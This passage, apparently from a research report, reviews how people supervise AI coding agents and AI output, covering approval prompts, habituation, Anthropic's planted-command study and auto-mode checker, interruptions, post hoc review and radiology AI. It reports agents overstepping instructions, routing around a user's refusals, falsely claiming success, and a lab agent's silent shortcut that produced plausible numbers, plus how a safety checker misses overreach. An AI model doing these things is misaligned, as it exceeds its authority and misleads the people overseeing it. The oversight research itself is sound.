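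The same difficulty affects Anthropic's comparison with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. Users may well read plans more closely, but they also have more to object to in a plan than in a request to run the tests, because a plan includes many choices and a user can send it back over one missing detail.

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows how strongly the approval rate depends on the mix of requests. Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action. They allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and blocked 59.6% of the excessive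 ones, for an overall approval rate of about 73%. This is well below 97% mainly because more than a third of the requests were excessive, and participants still allowed about four in ten of those.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code contributions to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in reviewers' earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines, a measure of effort, fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of contributions written by humans did not rise over the same months. Yu and colleagues consider habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, the best explanation. But better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments, and they did not measure the code's quality. Researchers need requests whose right answer is known beforehand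 to distinguish inattention from justified trust.

### A planted command

Anthropic reported such a test in the same August announcement. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ever ran.

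The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). The automated check used in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two rejected, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
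| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the check and the person to approve a command before it ran would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the check alone (89.0%).

If the testers and the check had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They caught fewer, so they mostly refused commands that the check would have stopped anyway. A second reviewer is most useful when it misses different commands from the first, but here the testers and the check tended to miss the same ones.

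Detection also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That fits habituation well. However, it is unclear from the published account whether the command appeared at a random point, so testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster.

The low catch rate may not apply to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Someone who knows which files matter might notice a threat to those files sooner. On the other hand, the testers could have been more alert than usual because they knew about the evaluation. The vendor ran the comparison for a company that sells the automated check, though it is hard to attribute the size of the gap to that alone.

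A reviewer must also let safe commands through, since a check that refused everything would catch every dangerous one. An earlier evaluation in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* measured both kinds of error. The automated check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

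Participants in Yan's experiment had no software background but blocked more than half of the excessive actions, well above 13.6%. They read descriptions in everyday language, had judged similar examples a few minutes earlier, and saw seven bad requests among 18 rather than one in a long run of safe ones. Yan's study and the testers' study differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

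Evidence from real use supports the experiment's result, but more weakly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, perhaps for different kinds of work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

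### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's usage study of February 2026, by Miles McCain and colleagues, suggests that people still supervise agents when they approve fewer actions one by one. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next.

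Anthropic interprets the decline in manual approvals and the rise in interruptions as a change of strategy. New users review each step when prompted for approval, so they have little reason to interrupt between prompts, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. If this interpretation is right, a formal design that counts only approvals would miss the oversight that experienced users do by interrupting.

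The reading is plausible, but part of the change may come from the software. A user who dislikes an action can refuse it at the prompt when the tool asks for approval, but has to interrupt when it doesn't, so the same objection counts as a refusal in one mode and an interruption in the other. According to a passage of the study reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), manual approval was then the default, so some users may just have been adjusting the product to a preference they already held. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who kept using the tool, presumably in part because they trusted it.

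The figures also don't show whether interruptions come at the right moment. Measuring that would require establishing when the agent went wrong, then counting timely stops, late stops, false alarms and errors nobody stopped. Anthropic's list of reasons shows that interruptions are only loosely related to mistakes. The largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% concerned an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. More than 90% of experienced users' turns ran without interruption, which could mean that the agent did well or that users weren't watching.

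Independent data show a similar rate of interruption. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate stayed stable over the months of the study. The study did not compare new and experienced users, so it neither confirms nor refutes the shift Anthropic describes.

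Most correction in the logs happened after the agent had finished its turn. Users corrected the agent, rejected the result or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted. Half of all turns ended within about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to notice an error and interrupt.

### Cues for stepping in

Most of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched an agent work. Those who looked at its log or written reasoning tended to glance at it to see whether the agent had done what it said. The developers relied instead on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with many turns. One developer had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour the agent began doing "random things" nobody had requested.

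These cues take almost no effort to monitor, which explains their appeal. A developer can notice that a job has taken ten minutes instead of one without reading the log. But watching the duration won't catch an error that an agent makes quickly, and a long run may only mean that the task is hard. The written reasoning can also mislead. One participant estimated that it was wrong about 10% of the time, and it sounded just as confident when it was wrong.

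Later surveys report more watching. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the output and intervened when needed, and 69.2% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents. Some of the difference may be because ticking an option in a survey is easier than describing a habit in an interview, and some may be because of longer tasks. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40.2% also said they sometimes let the agent run with little active monitoring.

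People step in mostly because of the direction the work is taking. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only about a third mentioned a risky command or a file that the agent shouldn't touch. Permission prompts, however, are designed around dangerous actions. If the agent working on the download button starts redesigning the shops' order page, each edit may be harmless by itself, and a developer could approve them all one at a time before noticing that the agent has strayed from the task.

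Refusing a single action doesn't always correct an agent's overall approach. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent while it was debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on by some other means, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Another method would have been welcome if the interviewee objected only to one command, but the prompt offered no way to object to the whole approach.

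### Why developers start again

When a run goes wrong, some developers abandon it. One participant told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent given the right context midway "doesn't get back on track", so they stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 37% of respondents often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused.

Starting a fresh session makes sense because a language model produces each response from the conversation so far, including its own earlier mistakes and the user's attempts to fix them. A correction adds to the conversation but leaves the wrong assumption in it. A fresh session removes both, and the developer can put what they learned into the opening prompt, where it can guide the work from the start. For a small task, this may take less time than continuing to correct the model.

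Restarting also discards useful context, and the conversation may not be the cause of the problem. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used an AI model to find cases in 20,574 real sessions where a developer objected to what an agent had done. Problems tended to persist across neighbouring sessions on the same project. A new session does not clarify a vague request that the developer repeats, or restore files that an agent has already damaged.

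The most common complaint, in 38% of cases, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In another 23%, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early, which is a problem for anyone who supervises by reading its messages. Only 9.33% of cases had a resolution recorded in the logs, and in about nine in ten of those the user had to correct the agent explicitly. Developers may have fixed many of the others by editing the code themselves, which the logs would not record.

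### When software answers the prompt

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. The mode remained optional for Enterprise customers and for users who access Claude Code through the API or cloud providers, though Anthropic planned a change for them too. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the next week on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

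In auto mode, Claude Code makes ordinary edits inside the project without a check, since the developer can inspect and undo them later. Anthropic explains that the model checking riskier actions receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its decision. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

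*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar checking model at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. The model is now the default for new users. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

Yan's experiment offers little support for the idea that fewer prompts might restore some attention, even though each remaining prompt is more likely to matter. For a second group of 44 participants, a model approved eight of the 18 actions without asking them and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no more than the people who had to judge all 18. A third group could set standing rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they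 were asked about.

Some of those approvals may have been deliberate. Yan counted an action as excessive if the task did not call for it, and nearly everyone was willing to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But in the group that judged every action, about a third let the assistant read private messages, which is harder to explain as deliberate.

Anthropic advises developers to review high-stakes changes personally. When auto mode is the default, developers who follow this advice have to remember to switch to manual approval before such a change begins.

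## Checking the finished output

Participants in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues discussed post hoc review more than any other form of oversight. The most thorough version is to read everything the agent has written. One developer did this for code in larger systems, because colleagues made decisions based on the developer's exact knowledge of how the code worked. Another sometimes reviewed an agent's changes more strictly than a person's. A third was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration.

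Reading all the code takes longer when someone else wrote it. One participant compared it to reading another person's handwriting. Another spent quite a while changing a font size because they first had to understand the agent's code. An agent may also alter other parts of the program while fixing a fault, so participants felt they had to review the whole output again after each round of corrections.

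To save effort, the workers used four heuristics: they judged the work by the agent's plan, relied on passing tests, looked over parts of the output, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know. A heuristic is sound if it would usually catch wrong output, which depends on the kinds of error it can reveal.

### Judging the work by its plan

Five participants treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. They could read it in a few minutes instead of reading the code or tracing the agent's steps. One developer built a routine around plans after finding that criticising every step took too long. The developer settled the product requirements first, then the technical specification, the interface and the implementation plan, and finally divided the work into tasks that the model could "blindly follow".

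The substitution is reasonable when the result would clearly show that the agent had departed from the plan. If the plan for the shops' order download specifies a button and the agent sends emails instead, anyone who opens the page will notice. The plan is much weaker evidence about steps that can't be seen in the result.

Passi and Singh describe such a case from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests agents on routine research tasks. The data came from videos of fruit flies exposed to a small LED light that turned on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off. It was expected to average each fly's speed for each condition, then average those results across the group.

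The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the team's margin of error for a correct answer, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. But the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". When team members examined how the agent had reached it, they found that it had skipped the calculation for individual flies. It had picked one fly with a lot of labelled data and in effect used that fly's values for all the others. By chance, this fly moved at close to the group's average speed.

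The method matters even when the number is right. Suppose five flies speed up by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 2, and an agent that uses only the middle fly also reports 2. If it uses only the fly that sped up most, it reports 4, twice the true average. Even the correct result from the middle fly doesn't show that one fly didn't react at all.

Reviewing the plan would not have exposed this shortcut, because the fault was in the execution, and the final averages did not expose it either. A fairly easy safeguard would be to require the agent to report the averages for each fly as well as the group result. A reviewer could then see at once if rows were missing or if every fly had the same speed.

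### Relying on passing tests

Developers also use tests instead of reading the code. Tests suit work that goes through many corrections, because a developer can rerun them after each one. One participant said that if people took full responsibility for the tests, and the tests captured everything the designer wanted, developers could treat the code as "a complete black box" and let the AI regenerate it whenever the requirements changed.

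Several participants acknowledged that this heuristic is only as good as the tests. It works best when the tests cover the cases that matter and were written or closely examined by someone who understands the requirements.

The weakness is easiest to see when an agent writes both the code and the tests. In the order download, cancelled orders must appear with a total of zero. An agent might misread this as an instruction to leave them out, then write code that removes them and a test that confirms they are gone. The test would pass because it contains the same mistake as the code. A test the developer wrote from the specification would fail.

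Tests also can't cover a danger nobody has thought of, such as the delivery note that begins with an equals sign. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which coding agents produced fixes that passed their tests but were still broken.

A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one, which shows only that the program produced the expected results for the tested cases. A failure shows that either the code or the test is wrong, and it gives the developer a specific place to look. Participants used failures to decide which parts of the output needed a closer review.

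### Taking a quick look

Many developers checked only selected parts of the output. One spot-checked whether an analysis had left out important files. Another read the method signatures, the lines that name each part of the program and list its inputs, and questioned any that seemed unnecessary. For large changes, a developer asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through the code and checked that the main components were there and properly connected.

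This works well for errors that look wrong, such as a missing file or an empty column, but badly for errors that look normal. The developer who read method signatures also compared the agent's changes with its explanation of them. That can reveal a mismatch, but if the agent misunderstood the task, its explanation may still match its code. Passi and Singh consider such explanations a poor substitute for a reliable record, because they can be incomplete or false in ways that are hard to detect.

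A quick look can also miss errors because they are rare. Suppose an agent has written 1,000 product descriptions and 5% of them contain a mistake. An employee checks ten at random and recognises every mistake they see. Each description has a 95% chance of being correct, so the chance of finding at least one fault is about

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, or 40%.

If 5% of the descriptions are faulty, an employee who checks a random sample of ten will find nothing wrong about six times out of ten. The employee would need to check 59 descriptions to have a 95% chance of finding a fault. If only 1% were faulty, a sample of ten would include a faulty one less than 10% of the time. Ten correct descriptions don't even rule out a high error rate, because a sample of ten would contain no faults about 6% of the time if a quarter of all descriptions were faulty.

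A small sample is therefore useful for catching very high error rates, such as a mistake in every second item, but is little help in judging moderate ones. Most quick checks also aren't random, because people tend to look at the beginning of a file or whatever catches their eye. An expert who knows where mistakes usually occur can find more of them by choosing what to check than by sampling at random, but someone who always reads only the first page may never see errors later in the file.

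Some quick checks use a graph to examine many data points at once. The lead researcher in the fly laboratory had such a check for a task in which the agent labels a fly's leg as in "stance" (planted on the ground) or "swing" (moving through the air). Tracking software first records the position of each leg tip in every video frame. The agent converts the positions into speeds, smooths out the noise, and labels the leg as swinging when its speed exceeds a threshold. It must label only the periods when the fly is walking, which a separate file records, because the legs also move during grooming.

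As a sanity check, the researcher looked at a graph of the left and right leg tips moving forwards and backwards over about two seconds. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line should rise while the other falls. If they don't, something has already gone wrong, such as the agent plotting the wrong body part. The check takes seconds and relies on a fact about flies that the researcher knows independently of the agent.

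But the graph can look right even when the labels are wrong. The programming language Python numbers list items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one. If an agent moves data between the two without correcting for this, every label can shift by one video frame. The program runs without an error message, the legs still alternate, and the walking periods seem to be in the right place.

How much such a shift matters depends on the research question. If a full step takes 20 frames, with one change from stance to swing and one change back, a one-frame shift mislabels two frames per step, or 10% of all frames. A count of the fly's steps would hardly change, but every measurement of the exact moment a leg leaves the ground would be off by one frame. The researcher could catch the shift by comparing a few labels with the video where the leg lifts, or by running the program on made-up data where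 the right frame is known.

### Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory

Some participants relied on the agent because they didn't know enough to check it. One had to trust the model about technical details of a code library they had never used. Another released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and said the code "looked legit". Reading every line is normally the thorough check that participants use the other heuristics to avoid, but a newcomer to a language can mostly judge only whether the code looks plausible.

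Workers here trust the output instead of learning the subject or finding an expert. This is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, or when a non-expert can judge the result. Someone who doesn't know Go can still see whether a page lists the right orders. It fails when only an expert would know what to look for. The same page might go wrong when two employees edit an order at once, and a newcomer may not think to test that. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard this heuristic as a sign of automation bias, although they also describe it as trust by necessity.

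As an extra safeguard, one participant gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. The value of this check depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match. The table compares the results for 1,000 questions if the agents' errors were independent with the results if both agents were wrong on 8% of the questions.

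| Result | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both agents right | 810 | 880 |
| Both agents wrong | 10 | 80 |
| Agents disagree | 180 | 40 |
| Share of matching answers that are right | 98.8% | 91.7% |

With independent errors, the agents give the same answer to 820 questions, and 810 of those answers are right. With shared errors, they agree on 960, but only 880 of those answers are right, so agreement raises the user's chance of a correct answer only from 90% to 91.7%. The second agent also exposes far fewer mistakes. Of the first agent's 100 wrong answers, the second disagrees with 90 when errors are independent, but only 20 when they are shared.

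Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because different AI models learn from much of the same public material and an ambiguous prompt can mislead both. On questions with many possible wrong answers, unrelated mistakes would seldom match, so agreement would be stronger evidence that an answer is right than it is in the table. But a shared misunderstanding could still lead both agents to the same wrong answer. Disagreement is a more dependable signal, because at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong.

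### How other people check

Scientists who write code for their own research usually have less support, such as code review by colleagues or a ready set of tests, than professional developers do. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from a survey in July and August 2025, almost all by people in the United States. Each researcher described one recent task and how they had decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. The table shows the share of accounts that mentioned each kind of check, out of the 506 that were clear enough to classify. Many mentioned more than one.

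| Kind of check | Share of accounts |
|---|---:|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the results | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Inspecting a graph or other image | 16.2% |
| Using their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Running a set of tests | 2.8% |
| Asking the AI to explain | 2.8% |
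| Asking another person | 2.0% |
| Calculating by hand | 1.2% |
| Asking a second AI | 0.4% |

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a check's formality matters less than whether it brings in evidence from outside the user's exchange with the AI. By this standard, the most popular checks, running the code and asking the same AI to explain it, are among the weaker ones because they stay inside that exchange. A hand calculation, a published result or a colleague's opinion comes at least partly from outside it.

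For some tasks, though, a weak check is enough. More than half of the accounts about graphs mentioned looking at the graph, and if the task was to change the colour of some bars, there is little else to check. Combining two datasets needs a stronger check, because code that matches the wrong rows can still run without errors. One researcher first tested the code on two small files made so that the correct answer was obvious. This simple precaution brings in outside evidence and would suit many office tasks too.

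The accounts of fixing errors are harder to judge. In 31 of 88, the researcher mentioned running the code and no other check. An error message may disappear because the AI has fixed the cause, or because it has removed the step that produced the message. Only 7 of 59 researchers working on mathematical problems relied on running the code alone. Others compared results with textbook examples, earlier programs or figures they had worked out by hand.

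Office workers describe a similar mixture of checks. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of that use. Of these people, 125 said they judged the output by clear criteria, such as whether it followed the request or whether the code ran, and 114 said they compared the information with outside sources. Another 77 said they used more subjective standards. A social care worker, for example, considered whether the AI's suggestions would be practical for an organisation with a limited budget.

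Only 23 described checking the sources the AI had cited. That check can reveal an invented reference or a claim that the source doesn't support. It is less likely to reveal that the AI ignored a better source, which an independent search might find.

Among the general public, searching elsewhere also seems to be the usual method. In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*) surveyed 1,503 people chosen to be representative of the US population. They asked an open question about whether people checked AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 25% mentioned comparing the results with other sources, often search engines and websites. A few compared several AI tools. Since the question didn't list methods to choose from, the true share could be higher. Many respondents used AI only for personal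 tasks or not at all, so the survey is weaker evidence about work than the one by Lee and colleagues.

The same check can be much harder for one person than for another. Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, studied how 12 blind people verified AI output in spreadsheet tasks where accuracy was critical. The participants used screen readers, which turn on-screen content into speech or braille. A sighted person can glance at a table and notice a blank column or one number far larger than the rest, but a screen reader user has to move through the cells one by one, with no easy way to get an overview. Kelley and colleagues note that the blind participants also cross-checked answers and used search engines, but that verification was more complex for them than for sighted users.

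*Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), an interview study of blind people who used AI for technical support, describes the extra work. Participants had to carry out each instruction, listen to the screen reader's response, and often go back to make sure nothing had broken. Something that takes a sighted person seconds could take them minutes. One participant, suspecting a personal mistake, tried the AI's steps for changing a screen reader setting two or three times before concluding that the instructions were wrong. A rule requiring every employee to "check the output" therefore takes some employees far longer to follow than others.

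### What prompts a check

In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 75% of those who gave a usable answer said they checked AI results at least sometimes, and 24% said they rarely or never did. People checked because they had seen the AI make mistakes, because the topic was important, or because an error could embarrass them at work. One respondent was following a company rule that required employees to check every response, but decided which ones looked suspect enough to check with a second tool.

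Others saw no point in checking answers they used for entertainment, or had come to trust the AI after many good results. Some said checking would cancel out the time they had saved. People can also check less as a project goes on. One researcher in the study by O'Brien and colleagues admitted that the longer they worked on the code and the more complicated it became, the less they read it and the more they just ran it to see what happened.

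*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, conducted around the start of 2025. Among those who used chatbots such as ChatGPT, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. One participant said they were more likely to check an answer if a mistake would have serious consequences, if they knew too little to judge it themselves, or if it seemed illogical.

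Workers often rely on the last of these triggers, an answer that seems wrong, but it is unreliable. In the US survey, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that such users may skip verification when errors are hard to spot. For example, an invented court case with a realistic name and date may look real.

Whether people suspect an error also depends on what they already know. *More Than Just Access* (2026) reports interviews with blind and low-vision people who used AI to describe images and read documents. They generally could not verify the descriptions independently, and found checking easiest when they already knew something about the content. One participant noticed a mistake in a measurement because they knew the subject. The AI had not signalled any uncertainty, so someone without that knowledge would have had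 no reason to check.

People may check AI output least in the fields they know least, partly because fewer mistakes look odd to them. Checking is also more work in an unfamiliar field, because the user has to find a good source, understand it and decide whether it applies. Lee and colleagues found that some workers had trouble improving AI responses in areas they did not know well. Workers who were more confident in their ability to do a task were more likely to report thinking critically about the AI's help, while those who were more confident in the AI were less likely to. The survey can't show whether confidence caused the difference.

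In the study by O'Brien and colleagues, programmers with less than about four years of experience tended to have more confidence in the AI than in their own ability to do the task, while more experienced programmers tended to have more confidence in themselves. A beginner who thinks the AI is better at the task may not feel entitled to overrule it.

However, some people check more when they know less about the subject. The participant with the three-part rule did this, and a respondent in the US survey skipped the check only when they knew the subject well enough to judge the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that experienced and inexperienced programmers reported similar kinds and numbers of checks. This doesn't settle whether unfamiliarity reduces checking, because programming experience is not the same as knowledge of a particular subject. But the evidence that unfamiliarity makes people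 worse at checking is stronger than the evidence that it makes them check less often.

Confidence is a poor guide to how well somebody has checked AI output. O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers how confident they were in evaluating the output, and found no clear relationship between this confidence and the number or kinds of checks they reported. This confidence was more closely related to confidence in the AI (a correlation of 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match) and to confidence in doing the task alone (0.30). Some researchers may have done checks they didn't mention, which could hide a real relationship. Still, when an employee says they are sure a result is right, a manager should ask what they compared it with.

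### What people report and what researchers observe

Almost all of these figures are self-reported. Some participants in the survey by Ryser and colleagues said they always verified AI output, but also admitted relying on AI summaries without question. They may not have thought that summaries needed checking, although a summary can leave out or distort a document's main point.

Reported rates of checking also vary widely with the question asked. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. This figure and the 75% of Americans who reported checking at least sometimes can both be true, because a person who checks important answers may accept the rest as they are. For the same reason, neither figure shows what share of AI output people check.

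Participants in Lee and colleagues' study reported "critical thinking" in 555 of the 936 examples (59%), but the term could include writing a better prompt as well as verifying output. Before answering, participants saw examples of critical thinking, such as checking whether code was accurate. These helped them understand the question but may have encouraged them to remember or exaggerate similar behaviour.

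Written accounts can also make people look less careful than they were. O'Brien and colleagues counted a check only if the researcher mentioned it. Somebody who wrote "I ran it" may have compared the results with an earlier study without saying so. The team therefore treats its figures as minimums, but acknowledges that some respondents may have wanted to appear more diligent than they were. Most respondents were using chatbots or simpler coding assistants, not agents that can write and run their own tests.

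Direct observation avoids some of these problems. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) gave 22 professional analysts AI-generated analyses and watched how they verified them. The analysts could read the AI's explanation and code, look at charts, and search or sort the data at each stage. They often began by working out what the AI had done. Once they noticed a problem, they turned to the data to check whether the results made sense.

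That order has a weakness, which Gu and colleagues illustrate with an invented example. An analyst asks an AI how many items bought in November were returned, meaning how many different products. The AI answers five. The analyst reads its explanation, which seems reasonable, skims the code and accepts the answer. Two colleagues do the calculation themselves and get two. The AI had counted every returned unit, so a customer who sent back several of the same product raised the total. The analyst discovers the mistake only by comparing the answer with the colleagues' work, but might have caught it sooner by looking at the returned orders from the start.

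The study is a good source on how professionals check an analysis, but not on how often they do it, because the researchers had asked them to verify the work. The analysts also couldn't ask the AI follow-up questions, though they might in an ordinary job. To find out how often people check, researchers would have to watch them during normal work, without telling them to look for mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues expect such observation to become necessary as agents take over more of the programming, because code and chat logs may not record the checks that scientists make, such as when a biologist glances at a graph and sees that the fly's legs alternate.

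## Weighing an AI prediction against professional judgement

An employee who doubts AI-written text or code can read it, run it or look up its claims, but a prediction offers much less to inspect. A radiologist may get a lung scan on which the software has circled a possible nodule, a small growth that may be cancer. A social worker may get a risk score of 17 out of 20 for a family. Neither result comes with reasons, so if it differs from the professional's own opinion, nothing in it shows which is wrong. The truth may take years to emerge, or may never emerge if nobody visits the family.

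In "Human Interaction with an 'Intelligent' Machine" (1987), Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods studied technicians who used an expert system, a program built from specialists' rules, to find faults in an electromechanical device. The program chose each test, the technician carried it out and entered the result, and the program eventually proposed a diagnosis. Its designers had left the technician little to do except collect data and accept or reject the answer. Sessions went wrong when an instruction was vague, when someone entered a wrong result, or when the device behaved in a way the rules didn't cover. Technicians who passively followed the instructions could then go a long way in the wrong direction. Those who formed their own idea of the fault, worked out what the program's tests were meant to establish and steered it accordingly did better. They could do this partly because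 they had the device in front of them, which gave them evidence that didn't come from the program.

### Judging before looking

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, compared three departments of a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists, recorded over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. In an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence*, Lebovitz (2019) reported that about a third of diagnoses involved AI.

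One department used an AI tool to look for lung cancer on CT scans, and another used one to look for breast cancer on mammograms. The third used one to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, an estimate that helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. All three tools used neural networks, had performed about as well as radiologists in published tests, and gave no explanation of their results.

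In all three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion before considering the tool's. Regulatory guidelines required this order for the two cancer tools, which displayed their marks only after a click. The bone age tool entered its answer in the draft report automatically, so forming an opinion first depended more on the radiologist's self-discipline.

A radiologist who sees the tool's circle first can no longer tell what they would have found unaided. Judging the image first preserves an independent opinion and reveals any disagreement with the tool. The tool and the radiologist differed in most of the cases observed in each department, and their bone age estimates roughly matched only about a third of the time. The cancer tools sometimes left out a spot the radiologist had found, but more often they marked extra ones.

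Disagreements with the AI tools made the radiologists less certain. One wondered whether she knew how to read bone ages at all. Radiologists also disagree with colleagues, but a colleague can give reasons. Radiologists usually ask for a second opinion only on a difficult case, while the tools supplied one every time, which added work even to simple cases.

### Questioning a result that has no explanation

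Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI results in their final diagnoses. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute this to "AI interrogation practices", by which they mean the ways experts relate a tool's conclusion to their own knowledge. A CT scan suits this work because it consists of many thin cross-sections of the body. The radiologist first searched the scan alone, scrolling through five-millimetre slices for an overview and then one-millimetre slices for detail. If the tool then marked a spot that the radiologist had not reported, the check went roughly as follows:

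1. The radiologist zoomed in on the spot and scrolled back and forth through the neighbouring slices. A blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, whereas a nodule stops abruptly.
2. They changed the contrast to examine the spot's size, shape and density.
3. They looked at earlier scans, if there were any, to see whether the spot had changed.
4. They accepted the mark, rejected it, or combined it with their own findings into a new assessment.

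One radiologist had missed three spots that the tool marked. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist recognised that two marks were on normal pieces of bone that can look like nodules, so he could reject them with more confidence than if he had simply disagreed with the tool.

These steps help the radiologist decide from the scan whether there is a nodule, but they don't reveal why the software marked the spot. The mark is only a reason to look there again. A professional can therefore make good use of a result that nobody can explain, provided there is something else to examine.

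The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day, spending an average of under three minutes on each. When the AI tool marked something unexpected, they usually glanced at it and dismissed it, often because it was a scar or a harmless calcium deposit. One radiologist said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

A hypothetical example shows how this habit could develop. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and five have cancer. The radiologist finds four of the cancers and clears all the healthy women. The tool marks all five cancers, but also marks 295 healthy women. It disagrees with the radiologist about 296 women, one of whom has cancer. At 100 patients a day, the radiologist would have to check about 30 extra marks daily to find one missed cancer every ten days. Dismissing all these marks would be right for 295 of the 296 women, but it would miss the one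 cancer the radiologist had overlooked, and catching such cancers is the main reason for having the tool.

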